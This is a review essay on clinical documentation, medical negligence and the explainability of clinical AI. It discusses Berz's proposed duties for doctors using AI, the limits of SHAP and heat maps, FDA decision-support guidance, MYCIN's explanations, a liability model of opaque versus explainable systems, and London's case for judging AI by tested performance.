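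Written reasons matter even more when a doctor departs from a guideline. According to Berz, a doctor who follows guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, will ordinarily have strong evidence that she acted reasonably. If she departs from an established protocol without an explanation, the court may infer negligence.

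In *Medico-legal issues related to emergency physicians' documentation in Canadian emergency departments*, Smith, Lemay and colleagues (2023) reviewed 1,628 emergency medicine cases that closed between 2016 and 2020. The cases came from the files of the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which supports doctors facing lawsuits and complaints. In 391 of them (24 percent), a medical expert had criticised an emergency doctor's documentation as missing or too brief. The cases included lawsuits, complaints to medical regulators and complaints to hospitals, whatever their outcome.

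The team then drew a random sample of 79 of the 391 cases and sorted the experts' 117 criticisms by stage of care.

| What the note left out or covered too briefly | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Assessment and investigation | 69 |
| Reassessments and test results | 17 |
| Discussions with the patient or a substitute decision-maker | 14 |
| Discharge planning | 10 |
| Communication with other clinicians | 7 |

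In 14 of the 79 cases, the experts also complained that they could hardly read the note.

The largest category includes missing differential diagnoses and reasons for decisions, "especially when excluding a more serious diagnosis". One composite example is a note that does not explain why the doctor ordered no imaging to rule out cauda equina syndrome, a dangerous compression of the nerves at the base of the spine. But the category also covers vital signs, family history and the timing of examinations, so the figure of 69 doesn't show how often the rationale was missing.

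The study also can't show that sparse notes lead to lawsuits or to losing them. It had no comparison group of notes that drew no complaints, and senior emergency doctors disagree about how much detail a note needs. Like the MDU's review of missed clots, it shows what experts look for once a dispute has begun. The reasons for ruling out a dangerous condition are among the main things they look for.

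### Whether better accuracy creates a duty to follow AI

If a program is more accurate than most doctors, a patient might argue that her doctor was negligent to ignore it. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably superior. But Berz argues that under English law, accuracy alone creates no duty to use a system or to follow it.

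The argument begins with the limits of accuracy figures. A doctor can rarely judge whether the patients in a system's data resemble her own, and a system that scores well overall can fail badly on unusual patients. Berz cites research in which models of a kind hospitals use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A system can also improve care on average while making it worse for a minority underrepresented in its training data. Berz rejects a standard of care that would sacrifice those patients to benefit the rest.

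It is also hard to know how much a particular doctor would gain from deferring to an AI system, because the system may outperform the average doctor but not this one, and developers seldom publish figures that would show whether it does. Berz also describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 realistic case descriptions, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better still because the two made different mistakes, which favours consulting a system over simply obeying it.

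Berz writes that the law's concern is "not with the average, but with the particular", but the woman's 2 percent risk is itself a statistic about patients like her, and doctors act on such figures every day. The better objection is that a doctor often can't tell whether her patient is like the people developers tested the system on. The point about individual skill is also hard to reconcile with an objective standard. An unusually good doctor may be right to trust her own judgment over the machine's, but a below-average doctor can't reasonably cite her own results as a reason to ignore it.

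Berz proposes a set of conditions in place of accuracy. A duty to use a system arises only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE or a medical Royal College has endorsed it, and doctors can find out beforehand what it is for, what data went into it and where it performs poorly. Once a system meets these conditions, the law should expect a doctor to use it or explain why she didn't. She might say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that the case lay outside its intended use, but "mere unease" would not be enough.

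A duty to follow the system's output also requires that the doctor be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made this recommendation for this patient. If she can and still rejects the recommendation, she should give reasons specific to the patient or to known limits of the system. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI.

Following a program's output is not automatically safe either. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because a program has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the program, the doctor's reliance on it would look reasonable at first sight. It would look much less reasonable if the program had never been tested on similar patients, or if other findings pointed to a tumour. When a mistake could be grave and the doctor can't discern the reason for the program's output, she may have a duty to investigate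 further. If an examination, scan or blood test independently confirms the output, she may rely on it even though she can't explain it.

### Whether existing tools can explain an output

Berz suggests that doctors could get this understanding from existing tools. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each of the patient's features contributed to an output. LIME makes many small changes to the patient's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. For images, Berz suggests heat maps.

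Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) write in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that LIME and SHAP build simplified approximations of complex models. They warn that these approximations can be unstable or unfaithful, that people can manipulate them, and that doctors may mistake them for the model's actual computation.

SHAP can also mislead when it works as designed. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The tool adds the patient's features in every order, measures how far each one moves the output, and averages the results. Suppose two programs estimate the woman's risk of a clot from her fast pulse and her contraceptive pill.

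| What the program knows | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 3% | 3% |
| Fast pulse only | 5% | 7% |
| Pill only | 5% | 7% |
| Both facts | 11% | 11% |

In Program A, the pulse adds 2 points if it goes in first (from 3 to 5) and 6 points if it goes in second (from 5 to 11), so its SHAP value is the average, 4. The pill's value is also 4. In Program B, each feature adds 4 points in either order, so both values are again 4. The two explanations are identical, but Program A reacts mainly to the combination of pulse and pill. If the woman were not taking the pill, Program A would put her risk at 5 percent and Program B would put it at 7. A doctor or judge who saw only the SHAP values could not tell which program had produced them.

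Heat maps raise a similar problem. Berz thinks a doctor may be liable if a map highlights a region that doesn't fit the diagnosis and the doctor fails to check the output by other means. Checking is sensible, but the mismatch may be an error in the map rather than in the diagnosis. A map that highlights the right region could also reassure the doctor about an output that the system reached for a bad reason. The legal scholars Boris Babic and I. Glenn Cohen have criticised post hoc explanations in general as "insincere by design".

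Berz acknowledges that the tools only reduce opacity and may overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. The framework must still define what counts as an explanation. If explanations must be faithful, few opaque systems will qualify, and doctors will remain free to reject their advice. If an explanation only has to be intelligible, the law could oblige a doctor to follow a recommendation because of reasons that did not produce it. A court could avoid this by asking for evidence that the tool tracks the system's behaviour, as it would ask for the error rate of a blood test. McCradden and Stedman would judge clinical AI by its tested performance and would not require reasons at all.

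The framework also leaves out language models, because Berz limits it to systems that find patterns in medical data and excludes generative AI. A language model can state its reasons in clinical terms without any added tool, but this satisfies the interpretability condition only if those reasons are faithful.

### When the records are missing

A patient who sues over an AI-assisted decision may find that nobody kept the evidence she needs. The system may have discarded its intermediate results, or the hospital may not have recorded which data were entered. Berz argues that courts can then draw an adverse inference, resolving some of the doubt against the party that should have kept the records.

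The principle is old. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith failed to return the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found, and the court allowed the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not taken mandatory noise measurements, so the court treated the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge drew no such inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

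For AI, much will therefore depend on whether someone had a duty to keep the missing record. The EU AI Act requires hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but patients usually have years to sue. Berz also recommends that doctors record how they interpreted an output and weighed it against the other findings. A doctor who wrote only "AI: low risk" would preserve the output but not her reasons for accepting it.

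Berz claims only that a party that chose to use an opaque system may not be able to use the system's opacity to protect itself. An adverse inference does not shift the burden of proof, and a wrong output is not in itself evidence of negligence, because even well-tested systems make mistakes.

### What professional bodies ask of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors. Its 2024 statement on AI makes doctors responsible for how they respond to a system's recommendation. They should be prepared to give a rationale if they follow the recommendation, and should document why if they depart from it.

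This means more writing for a doctor who disagrees with the system than for one who agrees. On a busy shift, that could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Berz's approach avoids the imbalance because the doctor would record how she reached her decision whether she accepted, modified or set aside the output.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, has focused on who should pay when AI harms a patient. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an AMA brief assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to protect patients from AI when so much of a system's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable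 when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the brief also criticises indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees in advance to cover another's losses.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November 2026, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

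Contracts can currently protect developers from liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The note would be at least as important under the AMA's proposed protection. To benefit from it, a doctor would have to show that she had used the product as intended, and the obvious evidence would be a record of what she asked it and how she used the answer. She would also need to know what information the product can provide. The AMA promotes explainability in decision-support tools, but one example it gives in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* is a grading of the medical evidence and its sources. Such a grading could help a doctor justify a recommendation without explaining how the system arrived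 at it.

### How doctors expect AI to affect their legal risk

Doctors' own expectations will affect what they write. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. Without mentioning the law, the interviewers asked the physicians what would make them confident in the system and what mistakes they expected.

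All ten worried that doctors would rely on the system without thinking, which could be grounds for a malpractice claim. Yet most described ignoring the system whenever it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. If doctors did this in practice, they would lose the system's help when it might have caught their mistakes.

Three of the ten doctors questioned whether they would have to document their decisions differently. One feared that a lawyer could use a recorded rejection to test how well the doctor knew the guidelines behind it. Another, who normally records a specialist's advice for protection, said "I don't have a great plan" for documenting decisions about AI. The doctors also expected to treat the system much like a consulting colleague, an idea that the "AI Colleague" model develops.

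Ten volunteers discussing a mock-up can't show how doctors in general would behave, and Mansi and Riedl call their findings formative. The interviews also measured what doctors believe about the law, and earlier research has found that such beliefs are often inaccurate. Those beliefs still matter, because a doctor who fears that a written disagreement will count against her may leave it out.

In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) propose that designers have AI systems provide "legally informative" material, such as a statement that the doctor is liable for the final decision. They also want doctors to know which information is "legally actionable", meaning that someone could use it in a lawsuit even though, like a doctor's note, it is not about the law. Such warnings would reduce uncertainty, but they could also encourage doctors to write for a future court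 rather than the next clinician.

### The duty of candour after harm

Some duties to explain begin only when something has gone wrong. In England, Regulation 20, made under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, imposes a duty of candour on healthcare providers. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient what happened, apologise and give an account of the known facts. The patient does not have to sue or prove negligence first.

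Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque AI makes it harder to be candid. They imagine a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department feeling weak and mildly confused. A triage program rates her risk of sepsis as low, so a senior doctor does not see her promptly, and within hours she goes into septic shock. The program gave great weight to her pulse, which her beta-blockers had slowed. The staff can't find out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the program works.

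Doctors often don't know why a patient deteriorated, and the duty of candour allows for that. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this ordinary uncertainty from opacity that designers built into a system. They think a meaningful explanation should identify the main clinical features behind the output, express the system's logic in medical terms, and state how reliable it is for patients like this one. They would demand more of a triage program than of software that schedules appointments.

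Their ethical case is stronger than their legal one. If a hospital told the woman that a program had wrongly rated her risk as low and that nobody could establish why, it would have given her the known facts. Regulation 20 does not oblige it to buy only software it can explain. Staff can also discover a good deal without access to the program's workings. In the example, they identified the beta-blockers as a likely cause of the error. To do that in a real case, they would need a record of the data the program received, its output and what the triage staff did in response.

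## The colleague's need to check: clinical collaboration

Unlike a court, the next clinician reads a note while the diagnosis can still change. Suppose the woman with chest pain comes back the following evening and sees a different doctor. Her calf is now swollen and tender, and her pulse is still above 100. The second doctor can learn from the longer of the two notes why the first doctor rejected a clot. It also records that the patient's legs were normal, which means the swelling is new. Signs of a clot in the leg add 3 points to her Wells score, raising it from 1.5 to 4.5. When the score is above 4, doctors usually treat a clot in the lung as likely and order a scan without relying on another D-dimer.

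With only the shorter note, she could not tell whether anyone had looked at the legs. A colleague needs to know what the writer excluded, on what evidence, and which new findings should make them reconsider. Even the longer note is weak on the last point, because its advice on when to return doesn't mention a swollen leg.

### What notes leave out when patients move

Intensive care patients have complicated histories, and the doctors who take over on the ward have usually not treated them before. In *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward*, Brown, Parsons Leigh and colleagues (2018) collected 7,052 progress notes on 447 patients who moved from intensive care to a ward in ten Canadian hospitals. Nearly all the notes were handwritten. On average, 59 percent of the lines in a note gave data such as examination findings and test results, 31 percent gave the plan and 10 percent gave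 the history.

The researchers then read 32 of the records closely. Doctors in both places routinely wrote down their plans but rarely explained the ones that needed explaining, such as starting or stopping a drug. In one chart a doctor recorded a family meeting about the patient's prognosis, but nobody recorded what the family and doctors had decided. Senior doctors often used phrases such as "I think", which show a colleague where judgment came in. Trainees, who wrote 73 percent of the notes with an identifiable author, hardly ever did.

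The last intensive care note and the first ward note often listed different problems. Of the problems listed in either note, an average of 42 percent appeared in both, and this average ranged from 20 to 65 percent between hospitals. Each list had about three problems, so a typical pair shared about two.

Some of these differences are harmless. A problem may resolve before the transfer, and doctors also have conversations that their notes may not record. The study did not test whether missing reasons harmed anyone. But one patient's intensive care note described several cardiac arrests after a hernia repair, while a ward note covered the wound, the staples and the need for a cardiology follow-up. Someone who read only the ward note would not know why the follow-up mattered.

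The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a "complex, collaborative activity" rather than a "solitary activity" inside one physician's mind. The first of its eight goals is better teamwork among professionals, patients and families. According to AHRQ, the team includes pathologists, radiologists and allied health professionals, each of whom can add to a shared record. A radiologist who knows why a colleague suspects a clot can look for it, and can say so if the scan suggests something else.

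Many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note and may weaken this record. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed clinicians about how they reason. The paper concludes that AI-generated notes often omit how a doctor's thinking developed, which a colleague needs to know to revise it.

### MYCIN and the program as consultant

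A doctor who asks a specialist for advice can also ask for the reasons. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford tried to make a computer program that could give reasons too. The program, MYCIN, advised doctors on severe infections. It was an expert system, which means it applied rules its developers had obtained from human experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN searched for rules that could settle the question, then for the facts those rules required, and prompted the doctor for any fact it could not work out.

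The doctor could type WHY or HOW in response to any of these questions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the doctor types WHY when MYCIN prompts for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN displays an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the infection began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

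If the doctor asks WHY a second time, the program displays the next goal, which is to identify the organism itself. She can also trace earlier conclusions by asking HOW. When she asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites another rule, which favoured that conclusion by 0.8 to 0.2. When she asks HOW it got the staining result, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

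These answers were faithful because MYCIN translated them into English from a record it kept as it worked. The record included every goal it pursued, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The explanations did not rely on estimating afterwards which facts had mattered, as those from LIME and SHAP do.

But a faithful answer could still be a poor justification. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a dangerous blood infection for which MYCIN recommended two antibiotics together. The rule did not mention the reason for combining the drugs, which was that they reinforce each other. An expert would know this, but a novice would see only that the program had a rule. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to help developers find errors, assure users that the reasoning was logical, persuade them to accept unexpected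 advice, and teach them. An explanation that was merely plausible could also assure and persuade, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is useful for checking the program's reasoning.

Early surveys suggested that doctors wanted this ability. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42. Doctors cared less about whether the program simulated their thought processes, which scored 0.64. The requirement that it "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45.

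In that last result, the physicians rejected a demand for perfection, which they could hardly make of a colleague either. Nobody asked them to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did, so the result doesn't show which they would prefer. They were also an unusual group, since 85 of the 146 had registered for a course on medical computing and the rest were among the 41 percent who replied from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors.

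### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, whether software is intended to let clinicians check its advice helps determine whether the government regulates it as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including much diagnostic software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's judgment instead of replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

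The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients, which must not involve an urgent decision
- the information the software needs about the patient, and how to obtain it
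- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

Developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review. The guidance adds that a doctor will better understand a recommendation by seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient.

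One of the FDA's examples shows how much disclosure this can require. A program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclose its purpose, its intended users and a summary of its performance. It still fails because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the records, whether the developers tested it on data they hadn't used for training, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A program for kidney failure passes if it identifies the treatment guidelines it uses, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports any missing data.

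These requirements cover both a program's reasons and evidence of its performance. A doctor who knows that a program has been inaccurate in patients like hers has good grounds to doubt its advice, even if its reasons look sound. The guidance is less demanding about whether the reasons are faithful. Under it, developers may need to run usability tests, but these don't measure faithfulness.

The exemption also excludes many of the cases in which a doctor might most want help. The FDA thinks people in a hurry are more prone to automation bias and unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may be exempt, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours is not. A program that estimated the woman's risk of a clot while she waited in the emergency department would probably be regulated as a device too.

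The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the limit on urgent decisions predates the revision. Earlier guidance placed it under the third criterion. The FDA moved it to the fourth without defining "time critical", so developers still have to guess which decisions the limit covers.

Software that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it remains a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval first. An image classifier is a device even if it comes with a good explanation of its output. American law thus treats a doctor's opportunity to check the reasons as a partial substitute for regulation, but it does not require every clinical AI system to give reasons. The exemption also does not depend on whether doctors actually check them.

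More specific rules for language models are still to come. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year.

### The "Oracle" and the "AI Colleague"

Even a doctor who can review an AI's recommendation may find it legally safer not to. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple economic model to examine how liability affects that choice. It compares an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which can justify its conclusions as precisely as a doctor would. The doctor tries to minimize her expected liability, which the model assigns as follows.

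| What the doctor does | Who is liable with the "Oracle" | Who is liable with the "AI Colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | Nobody | Nobody |
| Accepts wrong advice | Doctor and manufacturer share it, or the manufacturer alone | Doctor |
| Rejects correct advice | Doctor | Doctor |
| Rejects wrong advice | Nobody | Nobody |

A doctor who makes a mistake by following an opaque AI system can point out that its conclusion matched hers, or argue that the system was defective. But if the system's reasoning was shown, she had the chance to spot the mistake, as she would with a colleague's reasoning.

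Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *L* the cost of full liability, and *S* the doctor's share when she follows an Oracle that is wrong. Always agreeing costs her (1 − *p*) × *S* on average, and always disagreeing costs *p* × *L*. Agreement is cheaper whenever

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*)

If she would bear half the liability, this threshold is one third. With *L* set at 100 and a system that is right 70 percent of the time, agreeing costs her 15 on average and disagreeing costs her 70. Wei and colleagues conclude that opaque AI could encourage a new kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors follow the system to protect themselves.

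Following a system that is right 70 percent of the time may also be best for the patient if the doctor has no other evidence. The conflict arises when she has other evidence. Suppose her examination convinces her that the system has only a 40 percent chance of being right about this patient, and that the only other possible diagnosis is her own. Rejecting the advice would be better for the patient, but accepting it would still reduce the doctor's liability.

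With the AI Colleague, she can either agree every time, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, or assess each recommendation herself. Her success then depends on her diligence, *k*, and on how explainable the system is, *E*, both measured up to 1. The model assumes that she catches a wrong recommendation with probability *k* × *p* × *E*, and wrongly rejects a correct one with probability (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p* × *E*). Assessing recommendations herself is cheaper if

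*k* > (1 − *pE*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*]

For a perfectly explainable system the threshold is 0.5, whatever the system's accuracy. If *E* falls to 0.5 and the system is right 70 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.81. A doctor whose diligence is 0.8 would have a loss of 30 if she agreed every time. Checking a perfectly explainable system would reduce her loss to 17.4, but checking the less explainable one would raise it to 30.7, so she might as well agree. Better explanations therefore make independent judgment worthwhile for more doctors.

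The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Wei and colleagues chose the formulas for catching errors instead of estimating them from data, so the model assumes that explanations help, which needs to be tested in experiments. It also assumes that checking takes no time. The table overstates doctors' legal risk, because courts ask whether a reasonable colleague would have noticed the error. Wei and colleagues accept this standard but leave it out of the payoffs. Mansi and Riedl's interviews about the dosing system also showed that not all doctors expect agreement to protect them.

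By these figures, doctors may also have reason to prefer the Oracle. In the example, a doctor who follows it blindly faces a cost of 15, compared with 17.4 if she carefully checks a perfectly explainable system. The manufacturer has the opposite interest, since explanations move liability to the doctor. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, once a system is accurate enough for certification, its manufacturer should care more about explainability than about further accuracy.

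They make an exception for explanations that do not match how the system reached its conclusion. Such an explanation can make a wrong answer look right or a correct one look wrong, and even a diligent doctor may not notice. The manufacturer could then be solely liable, so a manufacturer that wants the legal benefit of explanations needs them to be faithful.

### The case for contestability

Contestability means that people who use an output or are affected by it can challenge it. One reason this matters is that a doctor may know something the program doesn't. Suppose a program rates the woman's risk of a clot as low and lists the facts it used. If her contraceptive pill is missing from the list, the doctor can add it and run the program again. If the program gives only a score, the doctor can accept or ignore it but can't correct it. Such a challenge may also help later patients by revealing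 that the program never receives information about prescriptions from another clinic.

Such challenges work only if someone has to respond to them. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, reviewed 12 database entries about American lawsuits and 19 about reported harms involving medical AI. Two lawsuits appear twice because both litigation databases list them. Most of the entries concerned clinical decisions, and in most of those an insurer or a state government, rather than a doctor, had used the software. Several lawsuits accused insurers of using predicted recovery times to deny care to elderly patients whose doctors had documented that they needed longer care.

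Doctors had more success challenging software built for their own use. After users complained, developers withdrew most of the poorly performing systems they had built for physicians, whereas patients had to sue to challenge an insurer's system. Databases of lawsuits and publicised harms can't show how common either outcome is. But the insurance cases show that good reasons are not enough, because the patients' doctors had already written theirs down and the insurers overruled them anyway. Mansi and Riedl therefore want designers to build tools for patients and their lawyers as well as for doctors, and want the law to make everyone who uses such software share responsibility for the harm it does.

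### When the doctor lacks the time or expertise

Checking an explanation takes time, and a doctor often asks for advice because she doesn't know enough to judge the answer. A family doctor who consults a neurologist may follow the reasoning without being able to tell whether it is right. If she consults an AI system, she is even less likely to know whether its developers chose their training data well. If she signs off on reasons she can't assess, the review adds work and creates a false sense of security.

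Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that clinicians often ignore AI tools, partly because the tools take too much time and mental effort to use. Adding an explanation may not help if the tool still presents a finished conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgment.

One reply is that explanations can be shorter and better suited to the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype whose users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the prototype gave only the explanation that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. The user could then ask for the intermediate steps, such as the breakdown of bone. The FDA similarly advises developers to put the information most relevant to the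 decision first and make further detail available.

A doctor also doesn't need to repeat the whole analysis to find a mistake. Even if she knows nothing about machine learning, she may see that a program was given the wrong age for a patient or is missing a drug. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements match at a particular moment. A program that uses only those measurements will make the same prediction for both. A doctor who has followed the patients will recognize the problem if she can see that the program didn't account for how they had changed.

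Sokol and colleagues would change the tool's task as well as its explanations. They want software to support the doctor's own reasoning, for example by countering her tendency to stick to a first impression or stop looking too early. In the woman's case, such a tool might prompt the doctor to consider what besides a muscle strain could explain the fast pulse. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research suggesting that doctors keep the most independence when the software gives its opinion after theirs. However, working in that order saves the doctor little time.

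None of this helps much when a patient may have minutes to live, or when the error concerns something the doctor doesn't know. For urgent decisions, the FDA keeps the software under device regulation instead of relying on the doctor to check it. The doctor would then rely on the program's tested accuracy, as she does with a D-dimer test.

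## The case for judging clinical AI by tested performance instead of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should base their trust in medical AI, as they do with a D-dimer test, on studies of its accuracy and not on reasons for each result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found the literature divided between those that follow London and those that treat explanation as an ethical principle.

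### London's argument

London begins by arguing that people expect experts to explain themselves because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer knows the loads on a bridge, the strength of its materials and the laws that connect them. She can therefore explain why the bridge will stand and why the client can change some parts of the design but not others.

Medical knowledge is rarely complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. Evidence that patients benefit from these drugs justifies prescribing them.

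A convincing theory can even lead doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed, wrongly as clinical trials later showed, that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group. In both cases, a doctor could have written a coherent rationale for the treatment.

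Doctors' judgment can be opaque too. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, and a doctor who allows for a patient's age or other illnesses may be unable to explain how she did it. Requiring AI to give reasons would therefore hold it to a standard that drugs and doctors don't meet. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) calls this the double standard argument and credits London with introducing it.

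London also thinks the demand for reasons could lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two programs for ruling out blood clots. One explains its outputs and detects 90 percent of clots, and the other gives no reasons and detects 95 percent. Of the 2,000 patients in the worked case, 300 have a clot, so the first program would miss 30 and the second 15. London would want good evidence that the benefits of the explanations outweigh the 15 extra missed clots. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no such evidence for it.

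His alternative is demanding. Regulators would limit each system to the tasks that studies have shown it performs accurately, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on data from several settings to find out where it fails, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. Someone would keep checking it once doctors were using it.

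The best-known challenge to this view comes from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to treat at home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

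London replies that the original model correctly predicted deaths under usual care, under which patients with asthma died less often. Using it to predict who would die without that care would be a mistake, since nobody had validated it for that purpose. London is right, but someone has to notice that the two predictions differ. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those records contained the same pattern. The visible weight on asthma revealed the problem before anyone was harmed, whereas a trial of real admission decisions might have revealed it only after doctors had sent some patients with asthma home.

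### Why post hoc explanations can't vouch for a single output

London's argument matters more if existing tools can't supply good reasons for an opaque system's outputs, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations can help people understand how a system behaves in general, but argue that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for an individual patient and fall back on intuition.

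Suppose a program reads the woman's CT scan and reports a clot, with a heat map that is brightest over one branch of the pulmonary artery. A radiologist who sees a clot there will naturally assume that the program detected it too. In doing so, she supplies the medical reason herself, since an artefact in the same place could have produced the same map.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the critics' case before answering it. It cites a study in which explanation tools produced reassuring results even for untrained models, and Ghassemi and colleagues' point that explaining an output does not justify it. But a faithful explanation can still give a doctor grounds to reject an output, for example by showing that the program reacted to an artefact.

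Heat maps may not be accurate enough for doctors to rely on. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of seven heat-map methods and ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. This doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful, since a faithful map would also miss the disease if the classifier had relied on the wrong part of the image. A doctor who sees a misplaced bright patch can't tell whether the map or the classifier is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations should not replace rigorous validation.

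### Reasons from the doctor instead of the tool

McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, agree with London that a doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, provided she knows that it works, for whom and with what side effects. They still want the doctor to give reasons for the decision. Her legal duty is to decide reasonably given everything she knows about the patient, and a program's output is only one part of that. They also worry that explaining the output shifts attention from the patient's wishes and circumstances to the tool.

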